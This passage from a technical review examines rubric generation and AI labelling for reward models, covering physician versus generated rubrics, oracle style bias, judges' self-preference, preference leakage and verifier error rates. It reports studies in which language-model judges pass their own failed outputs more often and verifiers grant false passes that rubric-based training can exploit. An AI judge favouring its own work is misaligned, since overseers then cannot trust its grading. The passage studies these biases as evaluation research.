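Dhole and Agichtein compared generated criteria with HealthBench's physician-written ones. A judge model rated the similarity of individual criteria. The overall score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 when the generator had only the question and 0.57 when the prompt also included physicians' rubrics for similar questions. The share of physicians' criteria with no generated counterpart also fell, from 56% to 41%, by a more lenient standard than RubricBench's.

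They also scored one physician-written answer per question with both kinds of rubric. Across 300 questions, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 with no examples and up to 0.55 with the retrieved rubrics. These correlations are across answers to different questions, so they aren't comparable with Rubricon's. Training usually compares answers to the same question, as Tkachenko and colleagues did.

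The answers averaged 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics but −0.035 under rubrics generated without examples. The published rubric for the woman in labour suggests why. One criterion is that the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", and it carries −5 points, so under HealthBench's rules an answer loses five points for doing the right thing. Five of the ten criteria have this mistake and add up to −17 points, while the other five add up to 17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

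When the prompt included rubrics for randomly chosen questions, the average score rose to 0.397, close to the physicians'. Random examples contain little relevant medicine, so the generator must have learned from them mainly how to write a rubric, including how negative points work. Part of the apparent gap between models and physicians was a mistake in notation, which a short check could have caught. Retrieving similar questions helped further. With the model's reasoning mode on, the correlation was 0.466 with random examples and 0.495 with similar ones.

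### Human and generated rubrics in training

Gunjal and colleagues made the comparison that matters most for a training method. They used about 3,500 HealthBench questions to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with different sources of reward. They then tested the copies on 1,000 other HealthBench questions, using the physicians' rubrics:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
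|---|---|
| An overall rating by a judge | 23.9% |
| An overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics generated without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics generated with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

With reference answers, the generated rubrics did as well as the physicians'. The 1.1-point lead means little, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one of the paper's experiments and 37.2% in another. Still, the physicians' rubrics showed no advantage, though they should have had one because the test used criteria from the same group of physicians.

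Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because the score dropped by nearly four points when the rubrics were written without reference answers. But the drop depends on which model writes the rubrics. In a further test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the score with physicians' rubrics.

A gap of more than 20 points in judging is compatible with roughly no gap in training. RubricBench consists of pairs chosen to be hard, while a training run uses ordinary questions and many answers to each, so mistakes on individual comparisons can average out. The policy was also weak. It met about a third of the physicians' standard, so it had many obvious faults, and almost any sensible rubric would reward fixing them. A stronger policy has fewer obvious faults, so its answers should more often resemble the pairs in RubricBench,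 where the missing criterion decides which answer wins. One experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak evidence that generated rubrics would match human-written ones in training a stronger policy.

### What is wrong with the criteria people write?

Human rubrics are slow to produce. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a ClinConsensus case took a physician 8 to 16 hours to write, including the clinical scenario, plus 2 to 4 hours for review. For all 2,500 cases, that is about 30,000 hours of writing.

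Experts also make some of the same mistakes as models. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour has four criteria about getting her to a better-equipped facility, which together account for 37 of the 75 positive points. Another criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but a separate one deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions, so an answer that earned the 7 points could also lose 10. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry questions from their tests because the expert criteria were vague or demanded inconsistent numerical precision.

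Physicians also disagree about how to apply criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. Missing information made disagreement more common. The rate was 28.0% for conversations that lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% for those with no uncertainty and 13.4% for those where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. The savings question also lacks information, so people might agree on its verdict less readily than RubricBench's single label implies.

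An odd weakness of expert-written criteria is that experts' own answers score poorly on them. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 ClinConsensus cases and had other physicians grade the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 out of 30. In Dhole and Agichtein's experiment, physician-written answers scored 37% on HealthBench's rubrics.

Physicians may have left out important points, particularly since most who answered the ClinConsensus cases were residents. But a rubric writer has hours to think of everything an answer could include, while a physician answering a patient picks what the patient needs to hear. Some of the missing two thirds is probably material a good doctor would leave out on purpose. A policy trained on such a rubric would still be rewarded for including it, whether a person or an oracle wrote the rubric.

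## Which of the oracle's own biases reach the reward model?

Crome uses a single model for all 60,000 questions, so any bias in that model can recur throughout the training data. The bias can enter through the choice of traits, their weights, the elements that supposedly raise or lower a trait, the wording of the edits, or the final check.

### How a habit becomes training data

One UltraFeedback question asks whether a sentence about a baby dressed in pink supports another about a man holding his daughter. Both answers in the pair say it is impossible to tell. When Srivastava and colleagues had two oracles name the traits that matter for this question, both included "confidence". That trait is sound if it means stating the right degree of certainty, but if it means a firm tone, the edits will teach the reward model to penalize expressions of uncertainty, which Fein and colleagues found many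 reward models already do too much.

In methods that use the oracle's weights, its emphasis on presentation can outweigh accuracy. For the global-warming question, its weights for Clarity, Format and Conciseness add up to 0.45, against 0.30 for Accuracy. In a weighted sum like the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an answer that fails only on Accuracy would score 0.70, higher than the 0.55 for one that is accurate and complete but fails on all three aspects of presentation. Crome discards the weights, but three of the five traits still concern presentation, so 60% of the edits do too, before any filtering.

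The elements can count a stylistic habit as a strength. In one example, the user asked for two potential causes of global warming, which already implies that there are others. The oracle still credited an answer for acknowledging other causes under both Completeness and Clarity, and listed suggesting a single cause as a flaw under Accuracy. Language models often add such caveats, and the Completeness upgrade ends with one that begins "It is important to note". A reward model trained on many pairs like this could learn to reward the caveat even when it isn't needed.

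If the oracle confuses two attributes when it writes an edit, it can also approve that edit at the final check. The Completeness and Clarity upgrades add the same sentence about greenhouse gases, but the oracle passed the first as a change in completeness alone and the second as a change in clarity alone, so at least one verdict is wrong.

### Does the oracle's prose win more often than it loses?

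The wording of the edits could teach the reward model to prefer the oracle's style, but Srivastava and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

An edited pair sets text that the oracle has rewritten against text by another model. The rewritten text wins in every upgrade and loses in every degradation. Suppose $U$ upgrades and $D$ degradations survive the filter, and the reward model adds a bonus $b$ to anything in the oracle's style. If it can't tell the two answers apart in any other way, the loss is

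$$-U \log \sigma(b) - D \log \sigma(-b)$$

which is lowest at $b = \ln(U/D)$. With equal numbers the best bonus is zero, so the taste cancels. With 60 upgrades for every 40 degradations it is 0.41, and the model prefers the oracle's version of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Recognising the edited trait reduces the bonus without removing it. If the trait already separates the better answer from the worse one by 2 points, the best bonus is still 0.23.

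Crome starts with equal numbers of upgrades and degradations, but its filter could upset the balance in either direction. The filter drops pairs that the baseline already ranks correctly with high confidence. Spoiling an answer is easier than improving it, so more degradations should be obvious enough to drop, leaving a surplus of upgrades. But a baseline that already favors polished prose will rank most upgrades correctly and be less confident about degradations that read well. The filter would then keep more degradations, which would train the model against the oracle's style. Counting the surviving pairs of each kind would show which effect is larger.

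Equal counts might not be enough anyway. In the global-warming example, the oracle's ordinary explanatory prose appears only in the preferred responses. All four upgrades that passed contain new sentences or phrases by the oracle, but only two of the five degradations do, because the other three mainly delete text or remove the table. Those two are also deliberately bad, one with false claims and the other with chatter, so the reward model can learn to penalize these faults instead of the oracle's style.

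Tie pairs offer some protection against the oracle's biases, since many of them put an answer and its edited copy under an unrelated question. But the filter keeps only the ties where the baseline scores one answer clearly higher. Because the baseline has never trained on the edits, the filter can't pick out the ties that would correct a bias introduced by training on them.

### Do models pass their own failures?

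A model that checks its own work may also be too lenient. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with 12 models from five families. Each model wrote answers, then judged its own and the other models' answers against one criterion at a time.

Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can verify. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 hidden tests of the code into criteria. They took only the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

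$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, while a judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. HealthBench has no program to settle the matter, so its reference was a majority vote of five models. These are the ratios for six of the larger judges:

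| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The study found that on LiveCodeBench, six of the 12 judges were more than 50% likelier to pass a failed output when it was their own. On IFEval, nearly every judge favored its own failed outputs, but none by more than 50%, and the effect was statistically significant for only two. Objective criteria therefore don't prevent self-preference, though its size varies widely.

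GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates its bias. The ratio implies that GPT-5 passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures, so even a moderate error rate on its own code makes the ratio large. A strong model's bugs may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all the judges misjudged them. Among the hardest programs, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 6.0 to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Difficulty seems to explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's leniency but only some of GPT-5's.

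On HealthBench, self-preference changed overall scores by up to 10 points out of 100. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high and GPT-5 scored itself nearly 5 too high. The Llama models did not favour themselves. These figures depend on the vote of five models, each of which agreed only moderately with physicians. The vote also included a model from each judge's family, which probably hides some of the bias. Leaving out the judge's family raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to about 1.67.

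Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication, global health and when to refer someone to emergency care. It also affected criteria that deduct points for a fault more than those that award points for a merit. Criteria about following instructions, which leave less to judgement, were among the least affected.

In Crome's check, by contrast, the oracle sees the original and its own edit together. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference to be considerably worse when judges compared two answers directly, perhaps because a model can then recognise its own more easily. In Crome, the same bias would lead the oracle to pass weak upgrades and fail sound degradations, because it would rate its own edit too highly in both cases. This would add to any surplus of pairs in which the oracle's own text is preferred.

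### When the judge is related to the author

A model can also favour the output of another model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then asked the three large models to compare the trained copies.

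Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two teachers. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involve Gemini, the model family that Crome's main oracle belongs to. These models are from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for later ones.

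The bias weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between judge and author of the training data | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Much of the leakage came from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers in a neutral style before judging, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting had almost the same effect. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82% of the time. A reward model also trains on many examples, so it could presumably learn to detect these differences even if the oracle can't.

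Leakage also depended on the type of training. It was 23.6% when a student learned to imitate its teacher's answers, but 5.2% when the teacher labelled pairs of answers and the student trained on the labels. Crome falls between the two, because the oracle supplies both text and labels but the reward model learns to score the text rather than write it. The second row of the table suggests that a reward model trained on Gemini's edits might favour a policy trained on Gemini's answers, even if the two projects had nothing else in common. Li and colleagues didn't test reward models or generated criteria, so this is an extrapolation.

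Leakage doesn't seem to explain Crome's published results. GPT-4 judged the policies, and it is more closely connected to the baselines than to Gemini's edits, since its ratings determined the original UltraFeedback labels. Leakage would be a much greater concern if a developer used Gemini both to write the edits and to judge the finished policy.

### Does it help that two oracles name the same traits?

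On 50 questions, the lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B shared 3.5 to 3.7 traits out of five, but this overlap needs careful interpretation even as a measure of consistency.

Three of the ten published counts of matching traits are wrong. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the published count is five out of five, but only three of Gemini's five traits have a counterpart, and two of those three each match two of Gemma's. The same double counting gives four instead of three for a task to correct a sentence. The count for a question about databases is too low because it omits "relevance", which appears on both lists. Correcting all three errors lowers the average for the ten examples only from 4.0 to 3.8, so there is a more serious problem than the miscounting.

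Nobody measured how much the lists for different questions overlap. Gemini's list for the question about the networking protocol TCP shares four of its five traits with its list for the global-warming question: accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. That is more than the two oracles' lists share, on average, for the same question. A high overlap between the two oracles may therefore show mainly that both use the same generic criteria for a good answer.

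The overlap also doesn't cover the elements, which determine what an edit does. Both oracles might list "conciseness", but one might define it as fewer words and the other as less repetition. This may help reconcile Crome's result with a finding from another study, GER-Eval, reported by Chen and colleagues, that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Crome's two oracles also come from the same company.

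Even identical lists would not show that the traits are valid. On the savings question from *RubricBench*, for example, two oracles could name the same five traits and both reward an invented interest rate. "Confidence" in the question about the baby may be an actual shared mistake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which also comes from Google, counted the matches, but they checked only whether two traits mean the same thing, not whether either belongs on the list.

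Judges' agreement can be superficial in the same way. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations from three leading judges. The judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Sharing the structure of a rubric accounted for 62% of their total agreement, and they agreed least about the best answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges relied on common surface cues. Reward models learn from individual answers, so the lower correlation is the relevant one for training.

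### Cultural, linguistic and political slant

No published study seems to have measured cultural, linguistic or political slant in the criteria that oracles generate for reward models, but slant could easily enter. Suppose a user asks how to respond to parents who want a say in whom she marries. An oracle might list "encourages the user to make her own decision" as a trait, while many families would give at least as much weight to keeping the peace. Crome would then use that trait to create upgraded and degraded answers, and its labels would treat the difference between them as one of quality.

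The closest work, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), audits benchmark questions rather than criteria for Western framing. It scores each question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, including whether the question demands exactly one answer and whether only written archives could settle it. Researchers could apply the same scale to rubrics. For example, a criterion that requires published sources would exclude knowledge that a community passes on by word of mouth. The scale would need refinement first, since every question received the same score for its reliance on English-language evidence.

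Language deserves a separate test. In Shan and Shao's formal framework, a rubric depends on the language as well as on the question and the subject, so an oracle could write different criteria for the same request in Polish and in English. A researcher could translate a few hundred questions, compare the criteria the oracle writes in each language, and ask speakers of each language whether the differences make sense. To test for political slant, they could swap the party or the country in a question and see which criteria change.

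### What reduces the oracle's influence?

Using models from different companies has the best evidence, though the evidence comes from judging, not from writing criteria. Pombal and colleagues replaced individual judges with a majority vote of five, one from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

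They attribute the benefit mainly to including accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to mixing families. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of the members when each judges alone, not the self-preference of their combined vote. It also associates more accurate judges with more self-preference.

A vote among judges can't remove errors that the judges share. When every model's program had failed a test, any "pass" was a mistake, yet the five judges still agreed more often than chance would predict. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree reduced self-preference on IFEval, but it wouldn't remove shared errors either.

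For Crome, a simple first step is to have a model from another company do the final check. Having two model families write the edits would also help, since neither family's style would then appear in the preferred answer of every upgrade. Using different models should work better than asking one model to play several roles, which only changes the perspective. Rewriting twice, as in *RATE*, would help more, because both answers in a pair would then contain the oracle's prose.

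Starting from rubrics that people wrote for similar questions can partly correct the oracle's idea of which criteria belong in a rubric, as Dhole and Agichtein found with physicians' rubrics.

*GrowLoop* (2026) uses judges from two companies to test a rubric developed from human examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with experts on 95% of decisions about fatal safety problems and 86% of decisions about quality, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 96% and 82%. Agreement with human experts is better evidence than agreement between models. But the 200 answers in the test were also used to develop the rubric, so agreement would probably be lower on new answers. Human examples also bring in the biases of whoever wrote them, which matters most for the cultural questions above.

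There seems to be no direct test of how well human audits find bias in an oracle's criteria, but auditors can probably catch obvious mistakes by reading a few hundred lists. If one list in 100 treats missing information as a gain in conciseness, a random sample of 300 lists has a 95% chance of including at least one such list, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. Auditors should write their own criteria before reading the oracle's, since it is hard to notice what is missing from a plausible list.

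Reading individual edits is less likely to expose a slight preference for the oracle's style, because no single pair would look wrong. Detecting it requires totals, such as the number of surviving upgrades and degradations, or a comparison with human choices. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4. Their measure of bias was 17.8 without correction and 18.3 when they changed the judge's prompt to counter the bias. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted the judge's scores to compensate.

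## How reliable are the labels a language model gives?

Language models now agree with people about which answer is better roughly as often as people agree with each other. When judging a single criterion, a good verifier matches a panel of leading models about 92% of the time. Whether the labels are reliable enough depends on how many are wrong, and even more on whether the errors tend in the same direction.

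### Three kinds of label

A preference label records which of two answers a labeller judged better. It can be wrong if the labeller misses a factual error or picks the longer answer because it looks thorough. Sometimes there is no right label because readers want different things.

A criterion label records whether an answer meets one item of a rubric, such as "states the maximum daily dose". There is usually a right label, because it depends mostly on what the text contains. The verifier can pass an answer that doesn't meet the criterion (a false pass) or fail one that does (a false fail). Even a correct label can be useless if the criterion is bad.

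The direction of an edit determines its label. The label is wrong if the edit didn't improve the trait, damaged something more important, or targeted a trait that doesn't matter for that question.

Edit labels have one advantage that is easy to overlook. In Crome, the original preference label decides which answer the oracle upgrades and which it degrades. Suppose that label is wrong, and the rejected answer is really the better one. Its upgraded copy should still beat it, and the chosen answer should still beat its own degraded copy. Only the original pair carries the mistake. (The wrong label can still mislead the oracle when it lists what raises or lowers a trait, because by then it knows which answer won.)

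### Random mistakes and mistakes with a direction

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$, and a labeller flips a share $e$ of the labels at random. A label favours $A$ if the person preferred $A$ and the label survived, or if the person preferred $B$ and the label flipped:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, the labels favour $A$ 74% of the time, and $A$ stays ahead for any $e$ below one half. In the Bradley-Terry model, 80% corresponds to a score difference of 1.39 and 74% to a difference of 1.05, so the reward model learns the right order but with a smaller score gap.

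Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels needed. At an error rate of $e$, they shrink the measured preference's distance from 50% by a factor of $1-2e$, so detecting the preference takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 2.8 times as many at 20%. A developer can afford the extra labels at less than a cent each.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but in 30% of cases the labeller ignores the content and picks the longer one. The shorter answer then wins only $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$ of the labels, which reverses the order. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 42% more precise. Close preferences are the easiest to reverse. With this labeller, the shorter answer loses whenever fewer than 71% of people prefer it.

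Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a labeller's mistakes are random or systematic, but error rates on different kinds of pairs can. For example, a labeller that is wrong on 5% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and on 15% of the pairs where the shorter one is better favours longer answers. Most of a language model's mistakes are probably systematic.

### Who labelled UltraFeedback?

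GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset, although Srivastava and colleagues call them human preference data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues list the annotator as "AI" in *UltraFeedback* (2023), and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also names GPT-4 as the judge.

*Constitutional AI* used AI labels for harmlessness in 2022, and other early work covered narrow tasks such as summarisation. Cui and colleagues wanted a large dataset for general use, so they collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included several sizes of the same model so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason.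 Comparing the scores gives the preference pairs.

To check GPT-4's labels against people's, three students compared 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average. Any two students agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, and random choices would agree 33% of the time. So GPT-4 was about as good a labeller as another student, which is reassuring, but the standard is low because the students often disagreed with each other.

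GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time, while each student matched the majority of the other judges 60% to 63% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the majority used for each student includes GPT-4's vote.

The students were better judges than GPT-4 on coding, mathematics and logic questions. GPT-4 called fewer ties than the students and marked the model under test as the loser more often. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts. The sample may have been small, though, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 19 questions.

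### What this means for Crome

The training data for Crome's main experiments contained no human preferences. GPT-4 ranked the original answers, and Gemini wrote the edits. The benchmark results are still valid because the benchmarks have their own labels, but the results only show what Gemini's edits add to GPT-4's ratings. People make different mistakes from GPT-4, so the edits might add more or less to human labels.

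When the oracle, Gemini, lists the elements of a trait with one answer marked "Accepted", it is explaining GPT-4's verdict. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can favour certain lengths, styles and positions. If Gemini shares one of GPT-4's preferences, it will easily justify a verdict based on that preference.

Harmlessness was not one of the four qualities that GPT-4 scored, and Cui and colleagues say they did not set out to include conversations about safety. A detailed, truthful answer to a harmful request could therefore score well on all four. Gemini did apply a standard of harmlessness, and this difference could explain why Crome's largest gain was in safety and why that gain nearly vanished with the more carefully curated Skywork data.

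### How often do people agree with each other?

A model's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. *TaP* (2025) measured both on a random sample of 300 pairs. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. Models agreed with people at about the same rate, with a maximum of 90.33%. Models agreed with other models more than 90% of the time.

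A second model clearly adds much less information than a second person would, because the two models tend to disagree with a person on the same pairs. Suppose, ignoring ties, that two models each agree with a person on 80% of pairs and with each other on 90%. Exactly one of them differs from the person on 10% of pairs, so both differ on 15%. If their disagreements with the person were independent, both would differ on only 4%. Some of that 15% will be cases where the person's taste is unusual, since two people also disagree on a fifth of pairs.

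Agreement between model and human labels can stay fairly high on subjective material. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared model labels with the majority vote of three people on 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. The labels matched 81.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

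Those labels came from scoring each answer and comparing the scores, which may work better than asking a model to pick the better answer. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested both methods on samples from three human-labelled datasets, and the score-based labels matched the human labels more often. This fits the finding by Pombal and colleagues that self-preference is worse in direct comparisons.

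Cui and colleagues found some benefit in showing GPT-4 all the answers at once. A reward model trained partly on those ratings predicted human choices on one dataset 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% when GPT-4 had rated each answer alone. On three other datasets, the two reward models were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy. The two sets of ratings also differed in format, since GPT-4 gave four separate scores in one and a single overall score in the other.

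### Checking one criterion at a time

The best figures on criterion labels come from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. Several verifiers then checked the answers, and so did a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which decided by majority vote. The table gives each verifier's agreement with the panel, followed by its false passes and false fails, all as percentages of all judgements:

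| Verifier | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False passes, medical | False passes, science | False fails, medical | False fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

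Every verifier makes more false passes than false fails. The imbalance is mild for GPT-OSS-120B. In science, GPT-4o mini makes more than four false passes for every false fail, and Qwen3-30B-A3B makes about 21.

Raw agreement makes a weak verifier look better than it is. In another part of the study, Qwen2.5-7B's answers met fewer than a third of the criteria before any training. If the same was true here, a verifier that failed every answer on every criterion would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

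Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two 95% to 97% of the time. There was no majority when the other two disagreed, so these figures probably leave out the hardest cases. The members also differ in strictness. On medical criteria, Gemini usually gave a pass when it disagreed with the others, while GPT-5.4 usually gave a fail.

### Is the panel right?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. They measured agreement using macro-F1. The F1 score for passes combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for fails, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. If half the criteria are met and the mistakes are evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails, a macro-F1 of 80 means 80%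 of the verdicts are right.

The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science, so the experts' judgments gave no reason to prefer the panel to this much cheaper verifier. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which was clearly worse but only 3 to 7 points below the panel's members.

The models' labels are closer to one another than to the experts' labels, as in *TaP*. Once a verifier agrees with the panel nine times out of ten, further agreement may show only that it shares the panel's biases. The experts are also an imperfect standard, because physicians often disagree on such judgements, as Borgohain and Mariathas found. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the panel's scores fall within the range of agreement between human graders.

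A program can check some criteria with certainty, such as whether a response follows IFEval's instructions or whether code passes a given test. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 language models as judges of both. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% on the instructions, and from 46%, worse than a coin toss, to 97% on the code. A model that did better on one did not always do better on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% on the instructions and 95% on the code, while Gemma 3 27B scored 89% and 77%. Developers should use a program instead of a language model for any criterion that a program can check.

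### Why verifiers pass answers they should fail

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false passes, collected during training runs, by the kind of mistake. The three kinds were about equally common:

- In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. "States the maximum dose and warns about alcohol" passes on the dose alone.
- In 35%, the verifier filled in something the answer never stated. An answer that says to take the medicine "with care" gets credit for the warning about alcohol.
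- In 29%, the answer was on the right subject but missed the specific point, such as giving the usual dose when the criterion asked for the maximum.

The medical examples are illustrations. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better verifier makes fewer mistakes but still errs in the same direction.

The first kind is partly the fault of whoever wrote the criterion, and splitting the criterion in two would help. Wording matters too. Under the verifiers' instructions, an answer need not give every example that a criterion lists after "such as" or "including". An answer can therefore pass "Warns about interactions, including alcohol and sleeping pills" without mentioning alcohol. If an oracle writes "including" before a list of items that are all required, it can change the label without anyone noticing.

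### Ten checks, one score

A rubric score combines many criterion labels, so small error rates add up. If each judgement is right 92% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten are all right is

$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$$

At GPT-4o mini's 82.9%, it is 15%. Most scores from a ten-item rubric therefore contain at least one mistake, even with a good verifier.

Training needs the better answer to score higher, but it doesn't need every label to be correct. Suppose two answers are checked against ten equally weighted criteria, and one truly meets one more criterion than the other. If each check has a 4% chance of being wrong, whether or not the criterion is met, the better answer scores higher about 73% of the time, ties 22% of the time and scores lower 5% of the time. With a lead of several criteria, it would almost never score lower.

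Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because Mahmoud and colleagues had each verifier judge the whole rubric in one call, so one misreading of an answer could affect several labels. At the same overall error rate, more score sheets would then be entirely right than if errors were independent, but the rest would contain more wrong labels on average. Grading the criteria one at a time changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so separate calls don't seem to make the individual labels much more accurate.

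### Which labels should people check?

People can't check every label, but they could check the ones most likely to be wrong, such as those on which models disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used three models as judges and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones.

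Those percentages match 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could be due to chance. If the counts are right, people reached a consensus on only 19 of the 50 pairs that split the models. People also disagree on many of the pairs that models disagree on, and for those a tie label may be more accurate than one person's choice.

A small gap between two scores is another sign that a label may be unreliable. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people were more likely to agree with a model about which conversation was more empathic when the model's overall scores were further apart. The effect was clear but modest: each extra point raised the odds of agreement by about 11%. Gaps on the six component scores did not predict agreement, so a small gap on one criterion may be a poor reason to ask a person to check the label.

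Having people relabel only the doubtful cases leaves many mistakes uncorrected. If three models label 1,000 pairs and agree on 700, the rates from the grammar study imply 158 wrong labels among the unanimous pairs and 126 among the split ones. If people then relabeled the 300 split pairs and got 80% right, the total would fall from 284 mistakes to 218, at a cost of $300 at a dollar a label. Of the remaining mistakes, 158 would be in pairs that nobody checked because all three models gave the same wrong label.

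In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label some of the pairs, and those labels guide the models on the rest. For each new pair, the system adds similar pairs that people have labelled to the prompt. Several models judge the pair more than once, with the answers in random order, and the system merges their verdicts. A separate set of human labels serves as a check after each round. The examples in the prompt can correct a mistake that all the models share, provided that people have labelled something similar.

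A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs of answers are labelled, as well as on who labels them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large model in place of human annotators and compares ways of choosing the pairs it judges. Reward models trained on these labels scored about 57% on RewardBench 2 when the pairs were random, and between 51% and 61% with two other methods.

Whatever rule decides which pairs go to people, people should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. If the models' error rate on these pairs were 23%, a sample of 400 would estimate it to within about four points. Sorting the errors by length, format and subject would then show whether they are systematic.

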